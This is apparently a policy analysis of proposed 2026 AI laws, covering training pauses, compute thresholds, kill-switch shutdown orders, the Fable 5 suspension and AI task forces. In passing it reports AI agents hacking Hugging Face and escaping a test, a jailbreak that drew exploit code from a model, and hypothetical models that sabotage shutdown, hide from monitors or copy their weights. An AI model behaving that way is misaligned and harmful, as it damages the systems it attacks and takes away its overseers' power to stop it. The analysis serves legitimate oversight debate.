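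Inspectors need to find a training run before it finishes. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a government can order its deletion but may never be able to prove to other countries that no copies remain.

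### A threshold that weakens every year

Researchers keep finding better designs and training methods, so the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations will, after *t* years, take

10^25 ÷ *r*^*t*

If the computation needed to build a given model falls threefold each year, a model that took 10^25 operations when the law passed would take 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, two years later. A developer could then use a ninth of the legal limit to build what the pause was supposed to stop. A developer who used the whole limit could build a model that would have taken 9 × 10^25 operations when the law passed.

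*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast the computing needed for a fixed performance falls. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that amount halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell about 2.7-fold each year. A newer estimate is 3.22-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.54 to 6.75), but it is based on the falling price of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. Barnett cites a range from threefold to 60-fold.

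| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the figure | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | Low end of the price-based interval | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| 2.7-fold | The 231 language models | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Common round figure | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6.75-fold | High end of the price-based interval | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | Top of Barnett's range | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Even the slowest of these rates would more than halve the computing needed within two years. At the fastest rate, a determined hobbyist could afford it. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after the main training run add a further threefold gain each year. The gains also vary widely between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much more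 capability the same training budget yields each year, and its highest figure is 16 times its lowest.

Past rates may also be a poor guide to progress under a ban. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the historical efficiency gains came from switching to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and from better balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. The gains also depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the improvement over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for runs of 10^16 operations it may have been only 20-fold. A ban on the largest runs might therefore slow efficiency research, because nobody could test new ideas at full size. But a threshold could work well for several years, then fail quickly after one new design.

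Regulators would need to lower the limit regularly, because the same model needs fewer chips over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well as computing. Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would probably require some restriction on research.

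### How long a pause would last

The sponsors' pause would end when a new department had staff and rules. An earlier American pause with a similar condition lasted more than three years. On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause was to last until the government completed a broad review and adopted a new policy.

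The review included two international symposia, a contractor's study of risks and benefits, and recommendations from an advisory board in May 2016. The White House published guidance in January 2017. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017, 38 months after it began, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Flu researchers had announced a voluntary pause in 2012 that was meant to last 60 days but lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

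Three years seems optimistic because the AI department would start from nothing and regulate a whole industry, while the health department already existed, had expert advisers and was dealing with research on a few viruses. On the other hand, the virus pause only withheld government money, and few companies stood to earn billions when it ended. AI companies would press to end their pause from the first day. The virus pause also let agency heads exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. An AI pause could include the same exemption, though almost any frontier model has some military use.

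Fast-growing computing capacity wasn't a problem for the virus pause, but it could be for an AI pause. AI companies could keep buying chips during the pause and restart with far more of them, which is known as compute overhang. Gan modeled how much of a delay this could cancel. In the model, going from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. Computing capacity doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns.

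Suppose a one-year pause comes at the very start. On a scale where capacity begins at 1, the uninterrupted path ends when it reaches 2^(18/12), or 2.83, so the work takes up 1.83 units. After the pause, capacity starts at 2 and has to reach 3.83. The finishing time *T*, in months, is therefore given by

2^(*T*/12) = 3.83

This makes *T* about 23 months. A pause of 12 months would delay the result by only about five.

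A fast restart isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example of a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety. An early pause still lowers the total risk, because the company later spends less time at the dangerous levels, but a pause that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, even an early pause could raise the total risk. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would reduce the overhang.

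### The laboratories' own pauses in 2026

The only known pauses in frontier training are those AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

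The pauses show that a company can stop training at short notice without shutting down its business, and that a pause needn't delay a release. Axios reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, six days after the held-back run could begin.

The companies' pauses are weak evidence about the effects of a legal ban. The companies chose which work to stop and when to restart, and they acted after specific incidents, not because a model had crossed a computing threshold. The August pauses were also too short to show whether staff would leave or rivals would catch up.

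### Would China take the lead?

ITIF (2026) argues that the Sanders and Casar bill would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage", because China won't stop when the United States does. Texas Association of Business' *Fear Is Not a Policy Framework* (2026) makes the same objection to the data-centre moratorium, which it calls a "bright white flag". How quickly China could take the lead depends partly on how far behind it is.

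Measurements from 2026 put the gap at roughly four to eight months. CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek admitted to being three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This figure may be too low, because *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. Correcting Epoch's figure for this would give a lag of nearly eight months, about the same as CAISI's.

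It is less clear whether China is catching up. DW says China's lag has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, despite American restrictions on chip exports. Epoch found that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks the American lead may be growing, because American companies are using AI to speed up their own research.

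If the United States halted AI research with a six-month lead, China could take longer than six months to catch up, because followers learn from the leader's papers and products and would soon have little left to copy. Gan uses a scenario in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. For both figures to hold in his model, the follower must initially get 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that export controls on chips could give the United States more time than the measured gap implies.

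Even a 12-month American lead would run out before the ban in the bill as written ended. If the pause lasted as long as the one on virus research, China could be ahead for more than two years. The objection is therefore strong against a long ban in the United States alone, and much weaker against a pause of a few months. ITIF goes too far when it claims that the bill would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks", because if China needed a year to catch up, nobody would advance the world's frontier during that year.

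The usual reply is that China and the United States should stop together and inspect each other. Rivals have reached verifiable agreements before, including on nuclear arms. Gan's model treats an AI agreement as a bargain in which each country gains from a joint pause but is tempted to cheat. In the model, the agreement holds only while each country's gain outweighs the burden of effective monitoring and a country that detects cheating still has time to respond.

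That time shrinks as both sides acquire chips. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier in secret at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. The agreement is workable only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months, so it lasts 18.9 months. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries also commit to matching safety research, which inspectors can verify. Without that commitment, halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. These durations depend on assumptions about what each government values, but more chips would shorten the follower's catch-up time regardless. An agreement that also slowed chip production would presumably last longer.

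Inspection would be difficult. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, and that even a country obeying the rules would have to convince its rivals that it had no secret research programme. President Trump's opposition to international control of AI is another obstacle.

### Lost benefits and irreversible harm

Opponents also argue that a ban would deprive Americans of AI's benefits. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He calls the benefits of AI "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative, and he wants safety research to continue alongside development. The medical argument is the most serious, because if a ban delayed the discovery of a drug by three years, the patients who died waiting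 for it would also suffer irreversible harm.

But today's tangible benefits come from existing models, and companies could keep using most of those during the pause. The pause would delay future benefits, but Castro's forecasts of those benefits are also predictions about what AI might become. He has a better case against the ban on warning traits, which could take useful systems off the market.

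Supporters of a ban rely on an asymmetry between the two possible mistakes. If the country delays AI unnecessarily, it can resume later, having lost several years of benefits. If someone builds a system that people can't control, there may be no later chance to correct the error. A ban is then worth its cost if

Δ*p* × *L* > *B* × *D*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, *B* is the benefit lost in each year of delay and *D* is the number of years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost as much as a thousand years of the delayed benefits. A three-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. Supporters therefore don't need to show that disaster is likely.

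Barnett also argues against waiting for proof, because nobody may recognize the point of no return when it comes. A model that can automate AI research could look harmless and still help to produce a dangerous successor. After that point, governments would have to control everyone who might run the model, which is much harder than controlling the few companies able to train it.

The weak point in this argument is Δ*p*. It could be close to zero if China continued its AI research, or negative if a less careful developer took the lead or the eventual restart was dangerously fast. Someone who accepts everything the supporters say about the stakes could still oppose a US-only ban and favour one that China also agreed to.

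### The free-speech challenge

A company could also argue that a ban on AI research violates the First Amendment. American courts have accepted part of this argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function, not any ideas it expressed.

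Courts generally judge laws of this kind by a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. The government must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. The pause would probably pass, because preventing a catastrophe is a substantial interest and a limit on operations applies whatever ideas the developer holds. A company would reply that the limit also stops harmless models, but the test allows a law to restrict somewhat more than necessary.

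Restrictions on research papers would be much harder to defend. A law against publishing a more efficient training method would target a paper's content, and courts usually uphold such laws only if they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The government nearly tested this in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

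Efficiency research is a serious problem for any long ban, because a limit on computing weakens unless that research slows down too. Congress could restrict large experiments without restricting papers about them. It could also attach conditions to research grants, since the law gives it more freedom to do that than to punish speech. Grant conditions worked for a while on stem cell and virus research because those scientists depended on federal money, but the leading AI companies don't.

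## Ordering deployed AI systems to shut down

A research ban would leave most existing models running. Some lawmakers therefore want the government to be able to shut down models that people already use. The Trump administration came close to doing this without a new law in June 2026, when an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer.

### Four kinds of order

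People use "kill switch" for orders with different effects. Under a capability requirement, a company must be able to turn its system off but doesn't have to do so. A suspension temporarily stops the service. A withdrawal takes a model off the market, and a destruction order requires the company to delete the model's weights.

On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act in the Senate. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but the companies would decide when to use it. Kennedy needed unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A separate House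 bill, Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government order a shutdown.

| Order | What the company must do | Can users get the model back? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability requirement | Maintain a working way to stop the system | They never lose it | Kennedy's bill |
| Suspension | Stop answering requests | Yes, once the order ends | Emergency order under the Kill Switch Act |
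| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model in a market | Only if the regulator allows it | European Union's AI Act |
| Destruction | Delete every copy of the weights | Only if someone trains the model again | Sanders and Casar's bill |

### An order under the Kill Switch Act

Before ordering a shutdown under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first, but neither could veto the order. The bill sets no standard of proof and doesn't require a hearing before the order takes effect.

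Besides the ten deaths and the sabotaged shutdown mentioned earlier, covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes $100 million in economic damage and a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This last category has no minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that deleted a file against instructions might qualify. The developer's main protection would be the rule that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

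The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face hack began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. But Anadolu Agency reports that the hack also involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already offered to selected customers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents escaped. Lieu and Moran could settle this by adding a sentence on tests that go wrong.

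A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow for an emergency. The secretary could order the company to stop inference (running the model to answer requests), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down, and the company would have to act "as soon as practicable". It would carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, by an audit or an inspection if necessary.

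Within 48 hours, the company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, and the bill doesn't take that power away. Customers could not appeal, and neither could the AI system, unless another law had given it the right to sue.

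The bill sets no end date for a shutdown order and no procedure for restarting a system. If the danger passed and the secretary did nothing, the company would have to go to court, possibly after the 60 days had run out. Congress could fix this by making each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the secretary renewed it with new evidence.

The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from a system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which is a more serious threat because a company that ignored the court would be in contempt.

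Two other provisions could weaken the law. A company is not in violation if a technical defect caused its failure to comply and it fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency. The bill also covers only companies that earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a new model would be exempt in its first year, when its developer knows least about it. The secretary could close that gap, since the bill requires the department to update its definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

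Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who thinks the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against cyber intrusions. He also expects companies to do the minimum it requires instead of competing on safety. Thierer is probably right about speed, because a company that saw its own model attacking a bank would presumably stop it before Homeland Security had finished consulting two other officials. But the power would still be useful if a company denied that anything was wrong, or wanted to keep selling the model while it investigated.

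### Other shutdown powers

The Kill Switch Act applies after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let the government act earlier. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senators have also discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block the release of a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Companies could challenge the decision in court. A judge is better placed to review a planned release than an attack in progress, because delaying a release by a few weeks doesn't prolong any harm.

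The European Commission can already seek the withdrawal of an AI model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it may ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model first and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. The company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

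The Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system, which keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recalling it, which disables or takes back a product that businesses already have. The distinction matters a great deal for a model that customers have downloaded, but very little for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. Either measure would apply only in the European Union, so Americans could keep using the same model.

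California's Senate Bill 1047, which nearly became law in 2024, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and its modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, added this limit after open-source developers objected that they couldn't turn off other people's copies. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the state attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

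Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The Kill Switch Act also has a $100 million threshold, so it has the same weakness.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go furthest, because the department that Sanders and Casar propose would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Deleting models has a modest American precedent. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had built with its users' photographs. But those models weren't evidence in an investigation of a disaster. If a superintelligence had harmed people, investigators would want to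 study its weights, which is presumably why the Kill Switch Act would preserve them. Thieves could steal preserved weights, however, so a reasonable compromise would be to suspend the system at once and destroy the weights only after investigators had examined them and a court had approved.

### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, and gave no details of the national security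 concern.

The directive imposed a licensing requirement under which Anthropic needed permission before it could let any foreign national use the models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The government didn't order Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

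The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting the suspension lifted. Even so, the comparison with other models is the right one, because a suspension achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

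The legal basis was uncertain too. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company by private letter that a particular activity needs a licence. It had regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this case the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

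Legal writers disagreed about whether the law authorized the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology, whereas the letter targeted the models themselves. It added that the Commerce Department's export bureau had said potential access isn't a release. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the order hadn't gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to.

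On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June also recorded Anthropic's promise to help officials draw up "protocols and standards" for its later models.

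The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have allowed this suspension. Fable hadn't resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor or caused $100 million in damage, and it was doing what a user had asked. The bill would also have given Anthropic a deadline for an answer and a named court to appeal to. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Lieu and Moran's bill would provide some of that process, though it addresses a different kind of danger.

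Anthropic described Fable as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but most of those must be people who merely could use it. Few could have come to depend on it in three days, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Businesses whose software automatically called the newest model had more trouble. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find all of these connections and to check customer contracts and data rules before sending the work to another model. The suspension also cut off cyberdefenders who were using Mythos, which could have made some systems less secure.

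### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy provides better evidence on the effects of a shutdown, because economists measured what happened to programmers. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, hadn't properly informed the people concerned and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. As with Fable, the company took its service offline because it couldn't quickly comply with a narrower order.

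David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied the block in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professionals in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, so that a holiday or a slow week across Europe wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the block.

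Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a jump in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, which may explain the recovery. If so, the lasting loss from the block was about one working day per programmer.

In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The earlier finding of a 50% loss is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting the effect of another shutdown.

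ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy blocked it in 2023, and programmers have since started giving AI agents much longer tasks. Italians could get around the block through a server in another country because OpenAI was still running ChatGPT there. That wouldn't work if a company stopped running a model altogether, and users would have to find a different one.

### Published weights are out of reach

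A government can shut down a hosted model by ordering the company to stop running it, because every request passes through the company's servers. Everyone who doesn't have the weights then loses access. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down the downloaded copies, because it has no connection to them and often doesn't know who has them.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, as with goods that have serial numbers. That is too broad for AI, since Anthropic had disabled Fable worldwide by midnight on the day of the letter. But the argument does hold for published weights. When the video company Runway deleted its copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, other people soon posted their own copies.

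In the Fable case, Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the disputed exploit. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. The Commerce Department could stop foreigners from using Fable, but it had no comparable way to recall a model that people had already downloaded.

A government could still make an open-weight model harder to use. It could order download sites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies from running the model, and prosecute people who offer it as a service. These measures would affect most ordinary users, because few people own the chips needed to run the largest models. They wouldn't stop a criminal group or a foreign government that already had a copy.

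The Kill Switch Act mostly does not cover open-weight models, because it does not apply to developers that give their models away. A cloud company that earned $500 million from running an open model could receive an order, but it would bind only that company. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an interview published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that the bill was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

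Lieu's focus makes sense while the strongest models are closed. But open models trail them by only about four to eight months, so turning off a closed model may delay wide access to its abilities by less than a year. The government would have more control over an open-weight model before its release, when a regulator could require the developer to test it and keep its weights private if it failed the tests.

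### Disruption and staged orders

The output lost in a shutdown depends mainly on how many people have a good substitute. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, and the number is presumably higher now. If 5 per cent of those 800 million relied on it for work and each lost one day's output, as the first Italian study implies, the loss would be 40 million working days, or about two hours for every employed person in the United States. If nine in ten of those workers could immediately switch to another model, the loss would fall to 4 million days.

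Both assumptions are guesses, and the effects of a sudden ChatGPT shutdown could be worse than either figure. Its users would all turn to rival services at once, and those companies might not have enough chips to serve them. A hospital that had built a model into its records system couldn't switch as easily as someone who uses a chatbot through a website.

A staged order would reduce the damage by stopping only what is dangerous. When it writes its rules, Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a graduated framework that includes slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving work to a backup or an earlier version. But the bill doesn't require the department to adopt such a framework.

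A staged order would have worked well for Fable. Anthropic was already sending some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The government could have told Anthropic to send all such requests there while it trained the new classifier, and everyone else could have kept using Fable for letters and spreadsheets. The final settlement was similar, but it came after 18 days without the model.

Shutting a system down in stages would be dangerous if it were resisting control, because a model that is copying its weights or disabling its monitors could use the extra time to continue. In such a case, the order should begin with a full shutdown and restore services later, as investigators learn which are safe. With either approach, the fallback has to exist beforehand, since a company can't move a hospital to an earlier model if it has already reassigned the chips that ran it.

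### Would the government have to pay?

The Kill Switch Act does not provide for compensation, but the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". A company could seek payment in the Court of Federal Claims, though it would probably lose a claim over a short suspension or a requirement to maintain the ability to shut its systems down.

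The closest precedent may be *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would go to more essential work. The Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to pay the owners, because it had restricted the use of the mines without taking possession of them. A company under a shutdown order would similarly keep its model and lose only the income from it.

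Courts usually decide whether a restriction on property is a taking by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. An 18-day suspension would have a limited impact. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat even a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. A company would have a stronger claim if it had to permanently withdraw a model that cost billions. But a company that invested after Congress passed a shutdown law could hardly claim that an order was unforeseeable.

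Destroying the weights would give the company its best claim to compensation. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and secret weights are arguably a trade secret. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, it held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property. The government would answer with *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered owners to cut down diseased cedars that threatened nearby apple orchards, and the Court didn't require the state to pay for the value of the trees. A court might well treat a model that had killed people like the cedars, but the company's claim would be much stronger if the government had only predicted that the model would kill people.

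Customers would have the weakest claims to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, so a buyer lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A hospital whose AI supplier had to shut down would probably be in the same position and would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

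Congress could promise to compensate companies for shutdowns that prove unnecessary. Officials might then be more willing to act on incomplete evidence, and companies would have less reason to fight an order. Promising to pay for every shutdown would be a mistake because it would insure companies against the cost of releasing dangerous models.

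## Task forces on existing AI systems

Officials who order a shutdown need to know what a system can do and who depends on it. Legislators who think they know too little to write AI rules often set up a task force first. Task force bills are the easiest of the four kinds to pass, because a task force costs little and usually restricts nobody.

### The parts of a task-force bill

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), which created a state task force on AI, has most of the usual features of a task force bill. Of the 26 seats, four went to legislators, two to state officials, and the rest to people from groups such as labour organizations, disability advocates, schools, AI developers and the businesses that use their products. Such a broad membership lets all these groups be heard but makes agreement difficult.

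Mississippi's task force, created in March 2025, has only seven voting members, all legislators or officials, according to the Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026). Outside experts can advise but can't vote. Such a group should agree more easily, but companies and consumer advocates have less reason to accept its conclusions.

The statute also determines what a task force studies. Colorado's had ten topics, from the definition of AI to facial recognition, and was required to meet only five times. A failed Connecticut bill would have required a study only of how AI would affect the state's own workforce and what that would cost. A panel could plausibly have completed that study in a few meetings.

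A task force also needs information and staff. Colorado's task force could "solicit and seek input", but companies were free to refuse. Members who weren't legislators worked unpaid. The legislature's research director could lend staff if there was money for it, and the task force could accept private donations to pay for more. Donations are risky because the most likely donors are the companies whose products the task force is studying.

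Colorado's task force had to report by 1 February 2025, and its statute expires on 1 September 2027. An expiry date, or sunset, prevents a temporary body from continuing after its work is done. Fixed dates can cause problems if a bill moves slowly. An Alaska resolution would have required a task force to report by 31 January 2026 and dissolve two days later, but the legislature still hadn't passed the resolution by mid-February. Guam's law avoids this problem by counting its deadlines from the first meeting. It requires progress reports after four and eight months, a preliminary set of rules after twelve and a final report within twenty.

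Most of these bills are weakest on what happens to the report. Colorado's report went to a legislative committee and the governor's office, and neither had to respond. A legislature could instead require a hearing or a vote on the recommendations within, say, 90 days.

### Powers to compel, test and decide

*Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies* (Rowell, 2026) compared 16 bills and resolutions from the 2025 sessions in 13 states and territories. Most would have created a body lasting 12 to 24 months. The bodies could gather information and recommend laws, but none could make rules or enforce them.

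Legislatures can give a temporary body the power to issue subpoenas. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had this power and used it to get records from the Federal Aviation Administration. An AI commission with the same power could demand a company's internal test results rather than rely on what the company chose to share.

Testing models requires a longer-lasting body with technical staff. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Steptoe, developers of advanced systems would have to take part, and the programme would collect data on the likelihood of events such as loss of control.

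*AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would rely partly on private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The draft would also give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a permanent basis in law and $300 million over three years, whereas Colorado's task force had no guaranteed budget.

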